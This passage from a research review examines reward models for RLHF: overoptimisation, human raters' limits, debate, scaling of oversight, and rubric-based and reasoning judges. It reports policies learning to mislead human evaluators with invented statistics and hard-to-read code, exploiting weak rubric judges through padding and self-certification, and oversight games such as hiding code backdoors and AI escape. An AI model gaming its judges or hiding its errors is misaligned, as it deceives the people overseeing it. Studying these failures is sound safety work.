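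Fresh comparisons attack the cause more directly. The developer trains a policy, collects comparisons of its new answers, retrains the preference model on them and repeats. The preference model then learns about the kinds of answer that the policy has begun to write. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement learning curve implies if a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new preference model for each. The final gain increases by

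β · d · log k.

Going from one stage to two adds 0.69βd, and going from three to four adds 0.29βd. The formula cannot hold for very large k, because it would imply unlimited gains from ever smaller stages.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A 7-billion-parameter preference model served as the gold standard, the proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. Once the KL divergence passed about 200, the first round's policy had a gold score below zero, while policies from later rounds stayed above zero when each round restarted from the original model. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

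Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Part of the benefit came from having more data, but fresh answers also mattered, since the collapse disappeared even when Wolf and colleagues kept the training set the same size or used only the newest comparisons. An ensemble that averaged the preference models from all rounds did no better than the latest model alone when the models were small, but it came close to pooling the data when they were larger.

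Starting each round from the original language model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's result kept the faults they had learned, and after overoptimising in the second round they did not recover, even with a better preference model. A developer who notices overoptimisation late may therefore have to discard the policy as well as the preference model.

Wolf and colleagues' gold model was about 17 times the size of the policy it judged, and its score for a given answer never changed. In real training, the fresh comparisons come from people, who have to recognise the better answer even when the policy has become good at producing answers that only look better.

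## Can people still compare the answers of models that outperform them?

A comparison records which answer looked better to someone with limited time and knowledge. That is usually the better answer when the question is easy, but on hard questions the person may miss an error, which then doesn't count against the answer. A policy can therefore earn more reward either by making fewer errors or by making errors that are harder to see.

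Suppose that 40% of a policy's answers are wrong and people notice half of the errors. They then find fault with 20% of the answers. Training could bring that figure down to 10% in two ways:

| | Answers that are wrong | Share of errors that people notice | Answers that people fault | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| The policy halves its errors | 20% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
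| The policy makes its errors half as visible | 40% | 25% | 10% | 30% |

Solving a problem and hiding the errors in a wrong answer earn the same reward, so training favors whichever is easier to learn. If the language model can't solve the problem, it can earn that reward only by hiding its errors. This requires no intention to deceive, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable.

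A preference model trained on these choices also learns the mistakes in them. These mistakes don't lower its held-out accuracy, because the people who made the held-out choices missed the same errors.

In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of health chatbots, workers reported that accuracy was hard to assess but felt more confident judging clarity, relevance and conciseness. They still penalised subtle factual mistakes that language-model judges tended to overlook. Expertise probably helps too, since ARGO's rubric for OpenAI's expert raters put more weight on not inventing facts than its rubric for ordinary users did.

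### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes errors harder for people to see. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People judged 250 answers from before training and 250 from after it. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per argument, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts.

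| Reward used in training | Change in how often people approved | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: preference model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions: model trained on verdicts about single arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

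True accuracy barely changed in any of the three. In the second row, people ended up doing worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds versus 540) and ran slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

The trained models invented statistics and quotations that readers found convincing, and their arguments no longer contained contradictions. Their programs were harder to read, so the students relied on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

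Only the first row involves a preference model trained on comparisons, and later work has cast doubt on that experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it cut the passages to about 480 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions then had no answer in the text that the policy saw. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the preference model, which never saw the passage at all, could not have rewarded it for doing so.

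Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model that could fit them, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again and hid them from the preference model, the policy learned little, though its accuracy did not fall. They re-ran only this one set-up and did not repeat the tests with people. They also found that the programming experiment truncated roughly a third of its problem descriptions, and they suspect that a tight limit on program length encouraged dense code.

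In that last test, the passages were again too short to answer from, so missing text explains why the model failed to learn but not why the original model got worse. Wen and colleagues told their critics that the limits were deliberate, because real raters don't have time to check long sources. That is true of many raters, but a developer would rarely also hide the source from the policy. The two studies agree on the main point. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and people approved far fewer wrong answers. Training produces persuasive errors when the judge can't check the answer or the policy can't find the correct one, and the original experiment had both problems.

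*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern but did not measure people's mistakes. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received a perfect satisfaction rating, but empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims all became more common.

### What it takes to judge long work

Three minutes was too little time for a passage of 5,000 tokens, and language models now produce much longer work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare reports, spreadsheets and other work that takes an expert seven hours on average to produce. Each comparison took over an hour. At that rate, a million comparisons would take 500 people a year of full-time work.

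Other studies report similar times. Experts in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) needed 68 minutes to compare two plans for testing an AI agent and the accompanying code. In *Counsel* (2026), reviewing a single run of an agent took 20 to 30 minutes. But raters in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) spent only one or two minutes on each short message or image. Specialists also charge more. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for cancer doctors on tasks that can take several hours, so one judgement could cost more than $1,000.

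Even with the extra time, the professionals in GDPval agreed with each other only 71% of the time, about as often as annotators do on ordinary answers. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Neither figure measures accuracy, because two experts can both prefer the better-looking spreadsheet and miss an error in its formulas.

How well people agree depends on what they are judging. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students used written criteria to decide whether an agent had completed a long computer task, and agreed on 89% to 99% of runs. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), annotators looked for the step at which a failed run first went wrong. They named the same step 40% of the time, and 38% of their answers were more than 20 steps apart. People apparently recognise a failed result much more reliably than they trace its cause, which is a problem for anyone who wants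 to reward good reasoning as well as good results.

Experts still outperform the best models on some tasks. *EuroExec* (2026) tested six leading models on 413 questions about business decisions. The best models solved about half, while human experts solved over 90%. People with more expertise than the models can still judge such answers, but doing so took more than 4,000 hours of expert time, or about ten hours per question.

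### When the answer argues for itself

A language model might also persuade its judges. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. People rated their agreement with a policy proposal before and after the conversation. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus, and AI raised donations by more than three times as much as canvassers did.

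The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to messages of human length and speed, the number fell to 12 and the lead over coached debaters disappeared. Whether the claims were true made little difference to listeners, who were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when a larger share of the claims were false (the correlation was 0.05).

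These experiments measured opinions and donations, not ratings of answers. Nobody paid the listeners to find errors, and a policy proposal has no correct answer. The experiments therefore don't show how often a language model could persuade a careful rater to choose the wrong answer. But they do suggest that a rater who can't check an answer's claims will be more impressed when there are more of them. The effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, but a rater chooses within minutes of reading, before the effect has had time to fade.

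### Giving the raters help

Defenders of human comparisons reply that people can judge with help from a language model, which can look up sources, point out faults or divide the work into smaller questions.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested how well people and an AI fact-checker could judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Careful human checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. Ordinary raters matched these labels 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them matched 80.6% of the time. The AI fact-checker, which had a search engine, was right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 sentences where it had little confidence, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Letting people decide only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

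Showing people the evidence that the AI had found, but not its verdict, raised their majority's accuracy on the 280 sentences to 84.5% and the overall figure to 91.3%. The gain is small because people decide only 15% of the cases:

0.15 × (84.5% − 60.5%) ≈ 3.6 points.

If the AI improves on the sentences it finds difficult, people will have less to add.

Also showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict was no better. These raters did very well when the verdict was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. After more practice, unaided raters reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set, and evidence no longer helped. Showing raters the evidence, reasoning and verdict together lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences.

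Jain and colleagues note in their review that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out faults in answers, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise found, in two studies, that none of the assistance methods it tested worked better than simply consulting the model.

Splitting up the task has worked better in at least one case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), 204 people checked legal claims against seven separate requirements, such as whether the debtor's address was in order. An AI assistant made them more accurate, and they generally did better than the assistant alone. They sometimes trusted it too much but still caught most of its mistakes. This kind of help suits work with a known list of requirements, which an essay or a research plan may not have.

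### Letting two models argue

In a debate, two equally capable models defend opposite answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. Researchers hope a debater with knowledge of the subject will expose errors the judge would have missed.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people across five experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

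So debate helped, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two statements. The starting point was low partly by design, because about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Weighted votes that combined several people's verdicts did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3% accuracy. Among language models acting as judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%.

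For preference training, it matters more whether debate still works when a policy trains against the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a smaller Gemini model as judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the policy also played a critic who attacked the solution, and the critic received the share of the judge's votes that the solution did not win. Kenton and colleagues knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

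Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less accurate as training went on, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% before declining. With a critic, the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate with a critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who lacks the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

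In early runs of this method, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting it to 150 words fixed this, much as a limit on length had removed the AI's advantage over human debaters. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers take such measures. Their judge was a language model, so the experiment doesn't show that human raters would resist the critic as well.

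### How far behind a judge can fall

Help that works for a slightly weaker judge may fail for a much weaker one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this using language models on both sides of four games. They rated each model's general ability on Chatbot Arena's Elo scale and fitted curves to show how skill at each game rises with general ability. They also considered oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so four stages that each work 90% of the time all succeed only 66% of the time.

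From these curves, they estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points, at which people prefer the stronger model's answers ten times out of eleven:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
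| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. Debate looks best, but a judge picking a side at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, in the main debate test, better judges were right more often, and better debaters were no better at misleading the judge. In the code game, general ability helped the attackers more than the inspectors, mostly because stronger models wrote more working backdoors, not because they hid them better.

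No people took part, and a single point on such a scale can't describe a person's ability. Someone may be much worse than a model at checking a proof but much better at knowing what their own customers want. The estimates still give a reason to expect that a method of assistance that works today will need to be tested again with each stronger model.

### Work that needs no rater

Developers can do without human judges where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and programming, but only to the extent that the check is sound. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues that used no preference model, a language model learned to write programs that passed two simple tests without being correct. Kenton and colleagues also found that training on known answers led to a larger gap between performance on the training problems and on new ones than training with an AI judge did.

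Kenton and colleagues name several kinds of work that such checks don't cover: summaries of long documents or agent runs, open-ended research, and judgements that trade one value against another. The limits of human judges matter more for some of these than for others. A bride asked which of two wedding toasts she would rather hear is right by definition, however capable the model that wrote them. But a summary of 500 pages can contain errors that its reader will never notice. Much valuable work involves both personal preferences and facts that are hard to check, as when a city chooses between plans for a flood barrier. Residents can say how much they would pay for safety or a view of the river, but the quality of their choice also depends on how well they can judge whether each barrier would hold.

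## Do judges that score separate criteria or give reasons do better?

Some replacements for the single score have a language model rate each answer on named qualities or check it against written criteria, and others have it write out reasons before its verdict. These methods break the judgment into narrower questions, which can be easier to answer. A resident who can't tell whether a flood barrier would hold can still say whether it blocks the view. Critics of the single score expect such judges to be easier to understand and harder to exploit. The new judges do make some faults easier to trace, but policies exploit them too, and published tests do not yet show that their labels and reasons describe what drives the score.

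### Thirteen questions and a weighted sum

Go and colleagues call their alternative a compositional preference model. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the prompt and one answer, then rates the answer from 1 to 10 on a single quality, such as whether it gives enough detail. It does this for 13 qualities, with a separate question for each.
2. The developer rescales the ratings so that each quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training data. The answer's length can serve as a fourteenth quality.
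3. For each human comparison, the developer subtracts one answer's ratings from the other's. Logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict people's choices.
4. The score of a new answer is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by its weight.

This is still a Bradley–Terry model, but the comparisons determine only 14 weights instead of billions, because the language model that answers the questions is not retrained.

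One prompt in the data asked what a person can create with the programming language Java. One answer said that Java is for creating applications that run on a computer, and the other said only "Robots". With GPT-3.5 answering the questions, three of the qualities contributed as follows:

| Quality | Weight | Rating of "applications" | Rating of "Robots" | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
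| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.17 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.23 |
| Factual correctness | 0.187 | 1.690 | −0.569 | 0.42 |

The weighted sums are 0.83 and 0.00. Since σ(0.83) is 0.70, the model would predict from these three qualities alone that 70 people in 100 would choose the longer answer. About half of the gap between the sums comes from factual correctness. An ordinary preference model would have produced only the two totals, without the table showing how much each quality contributed.

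### Where the improvement comes from

Go and colleagues also put their compositional models through the best-of-16 test with Claude 2. Each judge's selection beat a random answer this often:

| Judge | HH-RLHF | Forum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard preference model on Flan-T5 | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Flan-T5 asked only about helpfulness | 70.7% | not reported |
| Flan-T5 with six qualities | 75.4% | not reported |
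| Flan-T5 with all 14 qualities | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| GPT-3.5 with all 14 qualities | 81.0% | 67.2% |

On HH-RLHF, the compositional model clearly beat the standard one built on the same language model, by 15.4 points. But a single question about helpfulness, not split into separate qualities, accounts for 11.9 of those points, and the rest is within the statistical uncertainty. Go and colleagues suggest that they had too few comparisons to train the standard model well, while a language model trained on vast amounts of text can judge helpfulness without them. That would also explain why their more broadly trained single-score model did slightly better on HH-RLHF than GPT-3.5 with 14 qualities.

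The models were also small. The one that wrote the answers had 780 million parameters, and some of its answers were a single word. No people took part in the final judging, and the GPT-3.5 figures come from one trial. The results are therefore weak evidence about judging the long reports that current models write.

The evidence on overoptimisation favours the compositional design more clearly. Go and colleagues used more broadly trained preference models as the gold standard, fitted each design to those models' choices, and used it to select the best of up to 256 answers. The gap between proxy and gold scores grew more slowly for the compositional models. For the compositional model using Flan-T5, average proxy and gold scores rose together as the number of answers increased, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on both datasets. For the standard model, the correlation was 0.67 on HH-RLHF and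 0.06 on the forum questions. The compositional model using GPT-3.5 did better still, but Go and colleagues tested it only up to 16 answers.

The result is plausible because a model with just 14 weights has little room to pick up accidental patterns in the comparisons. However, choosing from 256 answers gives a KL divergence of only about 4.5, and every candidate is something the language model would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning can move further from the original language model and produce new kinds of answer that the model behind each question scores too highly.

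### Whether a label measures what it names

A "factuality" score is only the language model's answer to a question about factuality. In one of Go and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 gave an answer that credited the Mona Lisa to a late eighteenth-century painter a rating 0.28 standard deviations above average for factual correctness. It rated the answer "Robots" 0.57 standard deviations below average, although people do program robots in Java. Two examples can't show how common such errors are, but we would expect them if the rating partly measured how full an answer is.

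Later designs build the labels into the preference model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, started from a Bradley–Terry model built on Llama 3 and gave it a new last layer with 19 outputs, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They fitted these outputs to ratings from eight datasets. In the finished model, ArmoRM, a small second network reads the prompt and decides how much each label counts. It can give safety a large weight for a dangerous request and a small one for a mathematics problem. The score is

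R = Σ g_k(x) · ( r_k − λ_k · r_verbosity ),

where r_k is the score for label k and g_k(x) is its weight for prompt x. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

The subtraction is necessary because most of the labels were highly correlated with verbosity. Wang and colleagues choose each λ_k so that the corrected label is uncorrelated with verbosity across a reference dataset. If honesty and verbosity had a correlation of 0.8, verbosity would account for 64% of the variation in the honesty score, and the correction would leave only 36%. The correction guarantees zero correlation only over the dataset as a whole, so the corrected honesty score could still rise with length on some kinds of prompt.

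ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the first RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model it started from. It also learned from additional ratings and comparisons, so the separate criteria may not explain all of the improvement. The benchmark tests only the final ranking, not whether the "honesty" score measures honesty. Nadaf found that ArmoRM gave higher scores to confident wording and heavier formatting, while a Skywork single-score model gave them lower scores, but the test used only two pairs of answers for each property.

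Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, criticise ArmoRM for overlapping labels and for not testing the labels individually. Their model uses a concept bottleneck, which means it first predicts ten concepts, such as safety and readability, and then computes the score from those predictions alone. Because labels are expensive, their method estimates which missing label would be most informative and selects that label next. The model's accuracy on the concepts rose faster this way than when labels were chosen at random, while its accuracy on preferences stayed about the same.

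This does test the labels, but only against GPT-4o's labels, which were treated as correct for all ten concepts. A "safety" score, for example, is accurate here if it matches GPT-4o's label for which answer is safer. Laguna and colleagues also calculated the preferences as a weighted sum of the same ten labels, so the experiment can't show whether ten concepts are enough to explain human choices. They also warn that bottlenecks can leak, meaning a concept's number can carry information about something else. In a network trained to predict preferences, for example, small changes in the "readability" number might encode whether an answer is polite.

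*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes SARM, a reward model that uses a sparse autoencoder to find features in the activity of Llama 3's middle layer. The larger version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. SARM multiplies each active feature's value by a learned weight and adds the results to get the score. After the autoencoder finds the features, GPT-4o reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it.

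Some of the descriptions fit their features poorly. One feature with a positive weight is named "Ethical considerations", but one of the three published passages that activate it is an offer to answer further questions. Many polite answers end that way, so the feature may partly reward a stock closing line.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety. Scores rose for the preferred answers to dangerous requests and hardly moved for other answers, including the rejected answers to the same requests. This shows that the feature is selective and that a developer can adjust it, but not that it represents safety. Good answers to dangerous requests are often refusals, so a feature that responded to the wording of refusals would produce much the same result.

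SARM's readable features did not make it a worse judge. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an earlier Skywork model trained on a version of the same comparisons and 66.5 for ArmoRM. Skywork's later single-score model, trained on far more data, scored 84.1.

### Criteria written for each prompt

A rubric avoids fixed labels by listing what a good answer to one particular prompt should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, usually with a reference answer to work from. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers of a policy with 7 billion parameters. In the most readable version, it marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is

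r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a named pitfall counts 0.9. For the question about bread dough, a rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains what happens to the gluten | 1.0 |
| Mentions that the yeast produces gas | 0.7 |
| Gives a typical resting time | 0.3 |
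| Makes no false claims | 0.9 |

An accurate answer about gluten alone earns 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66. A longer answer that also mentions the yeast and a resting time, but makes a false claim about salt, earns 2.0 out of 2.9, or 0.69, so it gets the higher reward even though the judge noticed the mistake.

Gunjal and colleagues found that policies trained with rubrics did better than policies trained on a plain rating from 1 to 10. In one experiment they trained on 3,500 medical prompts and tested on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations:

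| What the judge used to give its rating | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and the answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The reference answer helped about as much as the rubric, and having both helped most. A language model's rubrics worked as well as people's when the model had a reference answer to draw on. This could lower the cost of writing rubrics, but someone still has to supply good reference answers. HealthBench also grades answers by rubrics, so it may favour policies that learned to satisfy rubrics. The same approach brought a smaller gain, up to 7% relative, on multiple-choice science questions.

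Gunjal and colleagues also found that more readable designs did worse in two other comparisons. A fixed list of general criteria for every prompt did worse than prompt-specific rubrics. The weighted sum did worse than showing the judge the whole rubric and letting it choose one overall rating, as in the table above. They note that explicit weights are easier to interpret but hard to tune. The rubric therefore helped most when it was given to a judge whose overall rating is itself hard to explain.

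None of their comparisons included a preference model trained on human choices. The gains show that a rubric improves a language model's ratings, but they don't show that training with a rubric produces better policies than training with a good preference model.

### How policies exploit a rubric

A rubric-based score can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps, they asked three leading language models to check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. They counted a mark as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

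With the weak judge, the share of new marks that were wrong rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters followed almost the same course when trained against the weak judge in medicine. This suggests that a more capable policy does not always exploit a judge more.

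Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the 53,447 wrong marks into three groups of roughly equal size. In the first group, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only one, such as when a rubric covers gluten and yeast but the answer mentions only gluten. In the second, the judge gave credit for something the answer had not stated. In the third, the answer made a claim on the right topic, but not the claim the criterion required. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the errors of both were split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

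A strong judge did not solve the other problem. After training with the strong judge in medicine, the three leading models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they graded by the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Their ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 suggest why:

| Quality, judged without the rubric | Change after training |
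|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on avoiding errors or unwanted material. A rubric writer can easily list the facts that an answer about dough should mention, but not every false or irrelevant thing it might say. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly. Its answers became longer and contained more incorrect claims.

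This directly shows that a written list can miss qualities that matter. However, it relies on language models to judge overall quality, which have their own biases. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not test whether rebalancing the criteria would prevent the decline.

The judge's biases also affect the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity, sycophancy and self-certification, in which an answer includes claims that it is good, among the biases that a policy can exploit. The policy that praised its own refusals under a reasoning judge exploited self-certification.

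Developers are trying to fix rubrics at several stages. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects before training starts, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the policy never trains on the same one twice. This may keep the policy from fitting one list too closely, but it can't add criteria missing from the original rubric.

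Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are when the policy can't see the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. Across four training runs, this measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with ratings from the three leading models. With the weak judge, it peaked within 100 steps of the true peak, while the reward kept rising almost to the end. The measure requires no outside judge, but it can't detect harm from following an incomplete rubric.

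### What written reasons add and cost

A generative judge can weigh considerations that nobody listed in advance. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared such judges with scoring models on three benchmarks. Their own judge picks the better answer immediately and can then reconsider briefly in writing before giving a final verdict.

| Judge | Parameters | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
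|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, single score | 70B | 95.1 | 73.8 | 70.2 | 79.7 |
| Skywork on Gemma 2, single score | 27B | 94.3 | 70.0 | 66.5 | 76.9 |
| ArmoRM, labelled scores | 8B | 90.4 | 69.3 | 59.7 | 73.1 |
| RM-R1, written reasons | 32B | 89.0 | 73.1 | 64.8 | 75.6 |
| CAMEL, immediate verdict | 14B | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
| CAMEL, written reasons | 14B | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |

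The single-score models still lead on the oldest and easiest benchmark, but CAMEL with written reasons leads on the other two. The comparison leaves out the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one of which beat RM-R1 on RewardBench 2, so it doesn't show which kind of judge is best. Higher accuracy may not help in training, since the more accurate reasoning judges of short stories usually trained worse policies.

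Giving reasons also takes more compute. A version of RM-R1 wrote about 900 to 1,100 tokens per verdict, compared with one token for CAMEL's immediate verdict and none for a scoring model. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt during training. At 1,000 tokens per verdict, judging each answer once would take 16,000 tokens per prompt, often far more than the policy wrote. The compute required is part of the reason developers still use weak judges for rubrics, and a policy can exploit weak judges more easily.

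Zhu and colleagues reduce the cost by writing reasons only in doubtful cases. They measure confidence by

c = | log P(first answer) − log P(second answer) |,

and accept the immediate verdict if c is at least 5, which means odds of about 148 to 1. This gives an average of 81.1, so it keeps most of the gain. It fails if the judge is confidently wrong, and a policy that trains against the judge has every incentive to produce such cases.

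### What a reader of the judgement learns

Defenders of the single score can object that these designs only shift what is hard to explain to the language model that rates the qualities or applies the criteria. An outside audit can also produce a rubric for an ordinary preference model, as ARGO does, while keeping the design that needs fewer resources.

A judge's written reasons may also not be the real reasons for its verdict. Zhu and colleagues reward their judge with +1 for a correct final verdict and −1 for a wrong one, whatever explanation it writes. A false explanation that leads to the right verdict therefore gets the same reward as a true one. They trained the judge on every pair twice, once with each answer imposed as the first verdict, to discourage it from simply repeating that verdict and justifying it.

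One of their control experiments suggests that written reconsideration matters much more on JudgeBench than on RM-Bench. They trained the same language model by reinforcement learning without the imposed verdicts, then tested it with and without the reconsideration text. On JudgeBench, it scored 74.2 with the text and 62.9 without it, while on RM-Bench the scores were 84.0 and 83.5. Even where the text helps, the experiment does not establish that the stated reasons are what changed the verdict. Testing that would require altering the reasons and checking whether the verdict changes too.

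Supporters of separate criteria can fairly argue that these do more than move the unexplained judgment from one overall score to several smaller ones, because a narrow question is easier to check than a broad one. A person or a second language model can judge whether an answer mentions yeast much more reliably than whether it deserves a score of 2.0. Separate scores also let Go and colleagues track which qualities rose as they selected answers more strictly, and they found that detail increased more than readability.

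The medical rubrics are the best example of this advantage. Mahmoud and colleagues could trace tens of thousands of wrong marks to particular criteria, and when they sorted the criteria, they found that nearly all the weight was on those that rewarded answers for including things. Anyone could have noticed that imbalance before training. But they had to ask judges who did not have the rubric to learn that the answers had become worse.
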